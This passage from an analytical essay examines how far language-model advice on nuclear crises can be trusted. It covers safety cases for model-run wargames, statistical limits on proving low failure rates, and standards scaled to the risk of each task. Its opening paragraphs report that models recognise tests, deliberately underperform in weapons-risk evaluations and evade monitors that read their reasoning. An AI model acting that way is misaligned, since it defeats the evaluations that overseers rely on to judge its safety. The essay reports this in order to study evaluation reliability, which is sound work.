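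Current models show signs of recognising tests. OpenAI's system card (its safety test report) for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more such signs than in earlier models, according to passages Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

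Mentions in the reasoning are an incomplete measure, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Researchers at Anthropic therefore experimented on the internal patterns associated with recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, another of the models in the nuclear benchmark. When they suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. Nanda lists this work among the case studies that influenced his team. Nobody seems to have tried this with nuclear scenarios, so it is unknown whether it would change any of the published nuclear-option rates.

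A ministry can reduce the problem by testing with material that resembles its real requests, including their attachments, abbreviations and half-finished sentences. It can also compare the answers it logs in daily use with those from its tests. It will not have logged answers about nuclear crises, but if logged and test answers to routine planning questions clearly differ, that would be reason to distrust the crisis tests as well.

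### A safety case for model-run wargames

A safety case would require, before a crisis, much of the evidence that an inquiry would look for afterward. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of dangerous facilities write them for regulators, who can then examine each claim and its evidence. A military force that wants to use model-run wargames in its planning could likewise be required to show that the games are fit to inform a particular decision, and to let an outsider check the argument before anyone relies on the results.

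Wargamers have long known how games can mislead planners, and Epstein matches their warnings with weaknesses in tests that use AI judges. Several would belong in a safety case:

| How the game can mislead | What the developers would have to show |
|---|---|
| The umpire decides what every move achieves, and so shapes the result as much as any player | The conclusion survives a change of judge and of judging method |
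| Umpires make rulings that break the rules because they have lost track of their assumptions | A log gives the assumptions and the reason for each ruling |
| The set-up pushes the model towards an action, and the final report presents it as the model's choice | Other actions could have succeeded, as the developers checked before the first run |
| A prominent conclusion rests on a handful of rulings | The report gives the number of rulings behind each conclusion |

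Some published nuclear games may not meet the requirement that other actions could succeed. In the desperate version of the contest in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, launching is the only way to avoid defeat. In the first-strike crisis in *AI Arms and Influence*, the leader reads in the prompt that success requires nuclear action. Both are legitimate experiments on how models respond to such pressure, but they don't give a planner evidence that a nuclear strike was the best option, because each set-up specifies that only nuclear action can succeed.

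Planners can also misuse a sound game to lend authority to a choice they have already made. They might run it until the model recommends their plan, or accept its advice only when it supports that plan, and then tell the minister that an advanced AI system reached the same conclusion independently. Epstein cites a working group of military analysts who define the opposite of a valid wargame as one that "appears valid and deceives the decision maker". The report on the Chinese ship had the same effect, though no one intended it, because it presented a chatbot's guess in the format of checked intelligence. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in and around nuclear command systems could create false confidence in the information that leaders receive. It calls on governments to examine both the command systems and the conventional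 platforms and sensors that feed into nuclear decisions.

Rules about the process might prevent this misuse, but better models would not, because a more persuasive memo lends the plan more authority. The rules could require the planners to write down the question, the number of runs and the voting rule before the first game, to keep every run, and to state what they would have recommended without the model. If the model's advice never changes a plan, the minister should know that the advice adds little independent support.

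Someone other than the planners has to check all this. Epstein proposes an audit by a person who did not write the scoring rules, much as the Air Force requires independent analysts for nuclear software. The auditor can verify the logs, the number of runs and the alternatives in the game, but cannot yet verify claims about why the model prefers one option to another. A careful safety case would therefore not depend on such claims. It would also apply to only one model version, and the developers would have to renew the evidence when that version changed.

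## Can the advice meet the nuclear standard?

Any safety case for a model's advice would have to include a claim about how often the advice goes wrong. Realistic testing can only establish that the failure rate is below some bound, and that bound is far higher than the limits the surety rules set for accidental detonation.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose an evaluator counts it as a failure if the model recommends a nuclear strike in a crisis where a panel of experts has unanimously ruled one out. The model answers $n$ independent prompts without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. With 95 per cent confidence, the evaluator can reject every value of $p$ for which that chance is below 5 per cent. The highest value left is

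$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

where the 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. The approximation works well once $n$ is above about 30.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 5, the number per prompt in the nuclear benchmark | 45% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 380,560, the benchmark's total | About 8 in a million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

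Five clean runs therefore can't rule out a model that fails four times in ten. A single failure raises the limit from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so showing a rate of one in a million would then take about 4.7 million runs.

The benchmark's total overstates the evidence about any one model, because it combines answers from eight models and a ministry would use only one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in roughly 29,600 escalation answers. If those answers were independent, its true rate would be below about one in 10,000. But they came from only 76 scenarios, and if answers within a scenario were always the same, the upper limit would be 3.9 per cent. The right limit is somewhere between the two, but the benchmark's design doesn't show where.

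### What aviation engineers found

Aviation engineers had the same difficulty decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that may fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail once, and running 10,000 copies at the same time would still take 114 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing could not establish such reliability.

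They allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but that testers can run quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second and the real system receives one input a month, the expected testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. A model that advises on nuclear crises could fit this description. Suppose a ministry asks it 100 questions a year and will accept a one in 1,000 chance of a failure in any year. The failure rate per answer must then be at most about one in 100,000, which takes 300,000 runs without a failure to show. A service that handles ten prompts at once, at 30 seconds each, would complete them in ten or eleven days. Three million runs would take about 104 days and three billion about 285 years, though a larger service could shorten both.

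Butler and Finelli add that the tester has to decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Testers can check a flight computer against its specification, but the depot question has no answer key, so the evaluator would probably need a second model to mark the answers. Nobody would review the bad answers that model passed. If it also wrongly flagged one answer in 1,000, experts would have to read 3,000 answers after three million runs, which is manageable, but three million after three billion.

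Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheap computing had made very large test runs feasible. They expected the remaining doubt to be whether the test equipment and the marking of the answers could be trusted. Language models are in much the same position.

### Why weapon designers can claim more

Nobody stages three million accidents with nuclear weapons either. Weapon engineers make up for this with knowledge of the design, and an earlier calculation by the same two researchers shows how much work that knowledge has to do. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, imagined an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it runs for another $t$ hours without failing is

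$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of lasting a million. Justifying a claim of a million hours after such a test requires strong reasons to have believed it beforehand.

For a weapon, some of those reasons come from physics. Engineers know how the barrier conducts electricity and at what temperature a weaklink fails. A language model has no comparable part that blocks a nuclear recommendation, so nearly all the evidence for the claim has to come from test results.

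A developer's good record adds little. If a method has succeeded in all $n$ of its previous uses, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at $(n+1)/(n+2)$, again for an observer with no other knowledge. For a company whose last five models all proved satisfactory, the chance that the next one will too would be six in seven, or 86 per cent.

Redundancy also helps less than it does in hardware. Butler and Finelli calculate that if three separately written programs each fail once in a million inputs, and a vote decides the output, the system fails only about three times in a trillion. This assumes that the programs fail independently. In an experiment they describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The average failure rate was 0.0007, so two typical versions failing independently should have failed together about once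 in two million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard, so when one program gets an input wrong, others are more likely to get it wrong too. Panels of language models have the same weakness, so a ministry can't multiply the models' error rates together to reach one in a million.

### A limit that holds only for similar prompts

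The $3/n$ calculation assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts officials will send. There is no archive of prompts from real nuclear crises to sample from, so the evaluator has to invent them. A result of no failures then applies only to prompts of the kind invented. If those were all short, in English and free of contradictory reports, the result would not apply to a long exchange in Japanese with three conflicting damage assessments.

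Engineers in other fields can often extend a result beyond the conditions they tested. A bridge that holds 100 tonnes will hold 50. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this reasoning fails for software, because particular combinations of inputs cause failures, rather than too much of some measurable stress. A model that rejects a nuclear strike after an invasion may still recommend one after a naval collision because of a phrase in the second prompt.

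Doubt about the sample puts a floor under any claim. Let $d$ be the probability that the test was unrepresentative, and $r$ the failure rate in use if it was. The overall chance of a failure on a given question is at least

$$d \times r.$$

An evaluator who is 99 per cent sure the sample is right, and who thinks the model might fail 5 per cent of the time if the sample is wrong, cannot put the chance of failure below $0.01 \times 0.05$, or one in 2,000. That is 500 times one in a million, and more runs of the same test won't lower it. A new model version also resets the count of clean runs to zero, unless the developer can show that the change could not have affected the advice.

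### A bad recommendation is not a detonation

Comparing these rates with the surety limits does not show how many times too dangerous a model is. The limit of one in a million applies to a nuclear explosion after an accident. A bad recommendation goes to an official who may reject it, and several other people have to act before a weapon is used. The recommendation may also be to make a threat rather than to fire a weapon.

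Comparing the two would require a calculation that covers the whole chain of events. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose borrowing such a calculation from civil nuclear power. Since 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark has been that a reactor should have less than a one in a million chance per year of releasing a large amount of radioactive material. Engineers estimate the risk with an event tree, which starts from a fault and multiplies the probabilities that each safeguard fails. Saltini and Pan suggest that states could agree on a similar limit for accidental nuclear launch, such as one in ten million per year, and apply it to the entire command system, including its people.

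Their example starts with an AI system that invents data about an incoming attack. Other systems may correct the data, operators may check it against the original sensor readings, and if both fail, someone may draw up strike recommendations from it. Suppose that this happens once a year and that the leader's own judgment is a third safeguard. To stay within one in ten million, each of the three could fail no more than about once in 215 times, because

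$$\left(\tfrac{1}{215}\right)^3 \approx 10^{-7}.$$

This again assumes that the operator and the leader err independently. A polished but false report could mislead both for the same reason, which would make the real risk much higher.

The proposal covers a gap in the surety limits, because a launch that a president orders after reading false data would count towards the total. Its weakness is that nobody has measured how likely a president is to follow a mistaken recommendation in a nuclear crisis. Saltini and Pan accept that states may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They argue that either finding would be useful, because it would show that a promise of human control is not enough.

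### The case for applying the full standard

Some specialists would hold anything that can influence a launch decision to the strictest standard. John Shanahan, a retired US lieutenant general, came close to this position in a September 2025 article for the Arms Control Association. He wrote that in nuclear operations "the standard for accuracy and reliability is absolute", and that language models were "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. He also invoked the precautionary principle, which requires people who want to introduce a risk to show that it is acceptable.

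There is a good argument for this view in the surety rules. They allow any use that competent authority directs, so they can't stop a strike that a president orders after reading a bad memo. Any protection against a bad memo has to come before the order. Someone who demands two independent barriers against a stray electric current therefore has reason to ask for at least as much protection against a false premise in the memo.

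But no source of advice meets an absolute standard. Sensors, intelligence officers and generals all make errors, and a president who accepted only perfectly reliable advice would have none. Even under the surety rules, assurance isn't absolute. A workable version of the strict view would therefore need a numerical threshold or a list of required safeguards, and Shanahan's article provides neither.

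The limits of such a rule are also hard to set. Shanahan warns that models used outside nuclear command could still affect assessments that later shape nuclear decisions, and he asks that officials at least disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. That request makes sense only if he expects some use to continue. The false report about the Chinese ship shows why he might, since the analyst was not working on a nuclear command system and a ban limited to such systems would not have applied.

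His description of the models is more than a year old, and they have since improved at many tasks. But in the 2026 benchmark, repeated runs still mixed nuclear and non-nuclear options on about a quarter of escalation prompts. A strict standard would still exclude those models as sources of recommendations.

### The case for comparing the model with what leaders have now

Christopher Ford, who carried out the duties of the State Department's top arms control post in 2020, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026) that a decision-support tool should be judged by whether it improves on the help leaders already get, not by its absolute value. He considers a president who has minutes to respond to an attack warning. The menu of prepared strike options is probably limited, and planners would struggle to remove a target or estimate civilian deaths for a new option in the time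 available. A tool that could do this might give worse help than a roomful of advisers with a day to think, but the president would not have that alternative.

This is persuasive for the task Ford describes, which is mostly calculation. He doesn't extend it to advice like that in the depot question. Deterrence and the control of escalation depend on the fears, values and politics of both sides, and he doubts that machines can handle either one at all. He sees some logic in autonomous nuclear targeting once an all-out nuclear war has begun, when the aim is to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons quickly. He acknowledges that this would be hard to reconcile with the 2024 statement by China and the United States on human control.

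A more direct defence of AI in escalation analysis comes from Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*. Robert Peters, of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, wants military planners to use models to estimate how an adversary would react. In his invented example, the United States destroys a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons, and the model forecasts the response:

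| Chinese response | Probability |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| None | 20% |
| Nuclear attack on the US base in Guam | 10% |
| Nuclear attack on Hawaii | 2% |

Peters would treat this as a single input and leave the decision to people. He argues that if models predict such reactions better than humans do, it would be irresponsible not to use them. But that condition is hard to test. An evaluator can check whether the model gives 10 per cent again, but not whether 10 per cent is right, because no such attack has ever happened. Forecasts of conventional military events could be scored against what followed, and good results would be some evidence. But they would not show that the model can tell a 2 per cent risk of nuclear attack from a 0.2 per cent one, a difference that could settle a planner's decision on whether to bomb Hainan.

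One kind of analysis makes use of the variation. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, describes simulations of American nuclear strategy in a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war in 2035. The researcher gives a model selected doctrine, history and wargame findings, makes it weigh escalation against restraint, and repeats the process hundreds of times under varying conditions. The aim is to explore how escalation might develop, not to predict it. A single surprising run is useful for this because it may reveal a path that planners had overlooked. The share of runs that end in nuclear use is less useful because it depends partly on the model. In the nuclear benchmark, changing the model could nearly triple the share of nuclear recommendations.

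None of these defenders relies on the wording of the surety rules, which only partly supports the argument that advice is exempt. The rules cover people who handle weapons as well as devices, and the Department of the Air Force manual also covers some software. As far as the public text shows, a model that only writes memos is outside their scope, but one whose list of targets passed into a weapon system without a person entering the data could well be inside it.

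### Is the human adviser a fair comparison?

The relative standard reflects an objection to the whole exercise, which is that human advisers are inconsistent too. Experts disagreed among themselves in the Taiwan Strait wargame, and nobody requires a national security adviser to give the same answer on different days. Governments manage this inconsistency with procedures for consulting several people, recording dissent and removing officials whose judgment has failed.

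Littlewood and Strigini make a version of this argument about surgery. Human surgeons make many errors, so an only moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk to patients, even if nobody could certify it to the standard of an airliner. The same could be true of a model that drafts nuclear options. However, hospitals know how often operations fail, while governments have no comparable record of nuclear advice. Nobody seems to have measured whether a person's advice is more or less stable than a model's.

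Models have an advantage over people in that an evaluator can ask a model 300,000 questions but can't ask a general that many. Demanding statistical proof from models alone holds them to a standard that people are exempt from only because nobody can test them that way.

The comparison is weaker for explaining mistakes, because investigators can question an adviser about a past decision, while a model has no memory of it. Panda and Reddie make a similar point about wargames, where much of the value comes from the discussion afterwards, as players explain how they reached their decisions.

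A human adviser can also lose a career or face prosecution, and knows this when giving the advice. Neither can happen to a model, so responsibility has to fall on the people who approved it, chose the prompt and acted on the answer. If a ministry has not named those people beforehand, each of them can blame the software.

The most serious difference is that one model can advise many offices at once. Imagine five advisers who each have a 10 per cent chance of making a grave mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three of them are wrong is

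$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.9\%.$$

If five offices send the same prompt to copies of one model with the same seed, they all get the same answer, and the chance that the majority is wrong is 10 per cent. The average adviser is no worse, but the offices can no longer catch mistakes by comparing answers. Withdrawing a faulty model would also leave all five offices without their tool on the same day, whereas dismissing one adviser leaves the others at work.

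Human advisers are not independent either. They attend the same colleges, read the same intelligence and may fear the same superior. The Knight and Leveson experiment supports this, because people wrote all 27 programs and still made coinciding mistakes. So the true figure for five human advisers is above 0.9 per cent, though probably still well below the figure for five identical copies. A ministry can lower the human figure by choosing advisers who disagree.

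The comparison with human advisers is therefore a good reply to the demand that models be perfect, but it doesn't justify giving a model an adviser's place. Procedures for human advice work because the advisers differ from one another and can answer for what they said. A ministry that wants to rely on those procedures has to limit how many of its offices use the same model and keep some advice that is produced without any model.

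### Requirements that rise with the role

Between exclusion and a simple comparison with people, several writers would match the requirements to the task. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, sorts possible uses of AI in nuclear command into three levels of risk:

| Risk | Examples |
|---|---|
| Low | Maintenance schedules, monitoring of equipment, training exercises |
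| Medium | Help with targeting, sorting and ranking information in command centres |
| High | Strikes without human authorisation, launch decisions driven by opaque models, crisis advice that people treat as authoritative under time pressure |

The last example depends on the people as well as the software. Officials with time to deliberate might treat a model's memo as a talking point, but at three in the morning they might let the same memo effectively make the decision. A ministry would have to base the risk level on the worst conditions in which officials might use the tool.

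Other writing from 2025 and 2026 supports some version of this approach. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes benefits in maintenance and operational planning, and recommends self-imposed limits elsewhere. Panda and Reddie propose that models write scenarios and sort notes for wargames while humans play them. Agahi notes that AI may be good at detecting a missile launch but may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether the launch is a real threat. She also suggests using AI to spot faulty sensor readings, which might have helped with the false alarms of 1980. In practice, nuclear work seems to be near the lower end of the scale. Scharre and Depp give cybersecurity for nuclear command systems as an example of current progress.

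Applied to the depot crisis, the approach would separate tasks that a single chatbot could perform in one conversation:

| Task | Possible error | How someone could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Find documents | Misses the report that the warheads survived | Run a second, independent search |
| Summarise reports | States that the warheads were destroyed | Read the reports |
| Estimate the chance of a second strike | Gives 90% when the evidence supports 50% | Ask other analysts, and score many such estimates later |
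| List options | Leaves out moving the remaining warheads | Ask planners to write their own list first |
| Recommend an option | Favours a nuclear threat without good reason | Ask other advisers, who may also disagree with each other |

A ministry could set a stricter limit for each successive task in the table. If it tolerated one error in 100 from document searches, it would need 300 runs without an error. One in 10,000 for summaries would take 30,000 runs, and one in a million for recommendations would take three million. These limits are invented, but any such scale would require the most runs for the task at the bottom of the table, where experts are least able to recognise failures.

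The tasks in the upper rows are easier to test, but that does not make them safe. If the search misses the report that the warheads survived, the summary, the estimate and the recommendation will all start from a false picture. Hays similarly rates sorting information as medium risk because it changes how leaders see the battlefield. People also tend to give tools new duties, as they did with the chatbot in the case of the Chinese ship.

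Even so, this is the most practical of the three approaches. It lets a ministry use models where people can verify the output, and it requires stronger evidence where an error could do more harm. It works only if the ministry sets the required level of evidence according to the decision the output will eventually inform, rather than what the task is called. By that standard, no published test comes close to justifying the treatment of a model's recommendation on nuclear use as more than one opinion among several.

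### Official tests and thresholds

American officials have described the role they want for AI in more detail than the test it must pass. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Hays, who quotes the statement, reported in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command. He recommends the highest standards of validation, independent audits and continuous monitoring for any AI used there, but he sets no pass marks for his risk levels.

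Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) report in *The NDAA* that Congress's defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop standards and other policies for its use of AI. The act also sets up an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials to formulate policy on evaluation, among other matters. These provisions concern military AI in general. If there is a threshold for advice to the president, it could be in classified rules. The threshold of one in ten million is a proposal by two researchers, Saltini and Pan.

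A public threshold would first need a definition of failure. Saltini and Pan explain the regulator's approach with the example of a parachute. The rule requires the parachute to open above 5,000 feet and leaves the method to the manufacturer, and anyone watching can see whether it did. Rules for some properties of advice could be written the same way. One might require that the recommendation cross the nuclear threshold in no more than one in 1,000 pairs of paraphrased prompts, which an evaluator could check by counting. A rule that the recommendation must be sound has no such observable result. A model could therefore pass an official stability test while the officials who set it still disagreed about whether its advice was sound.
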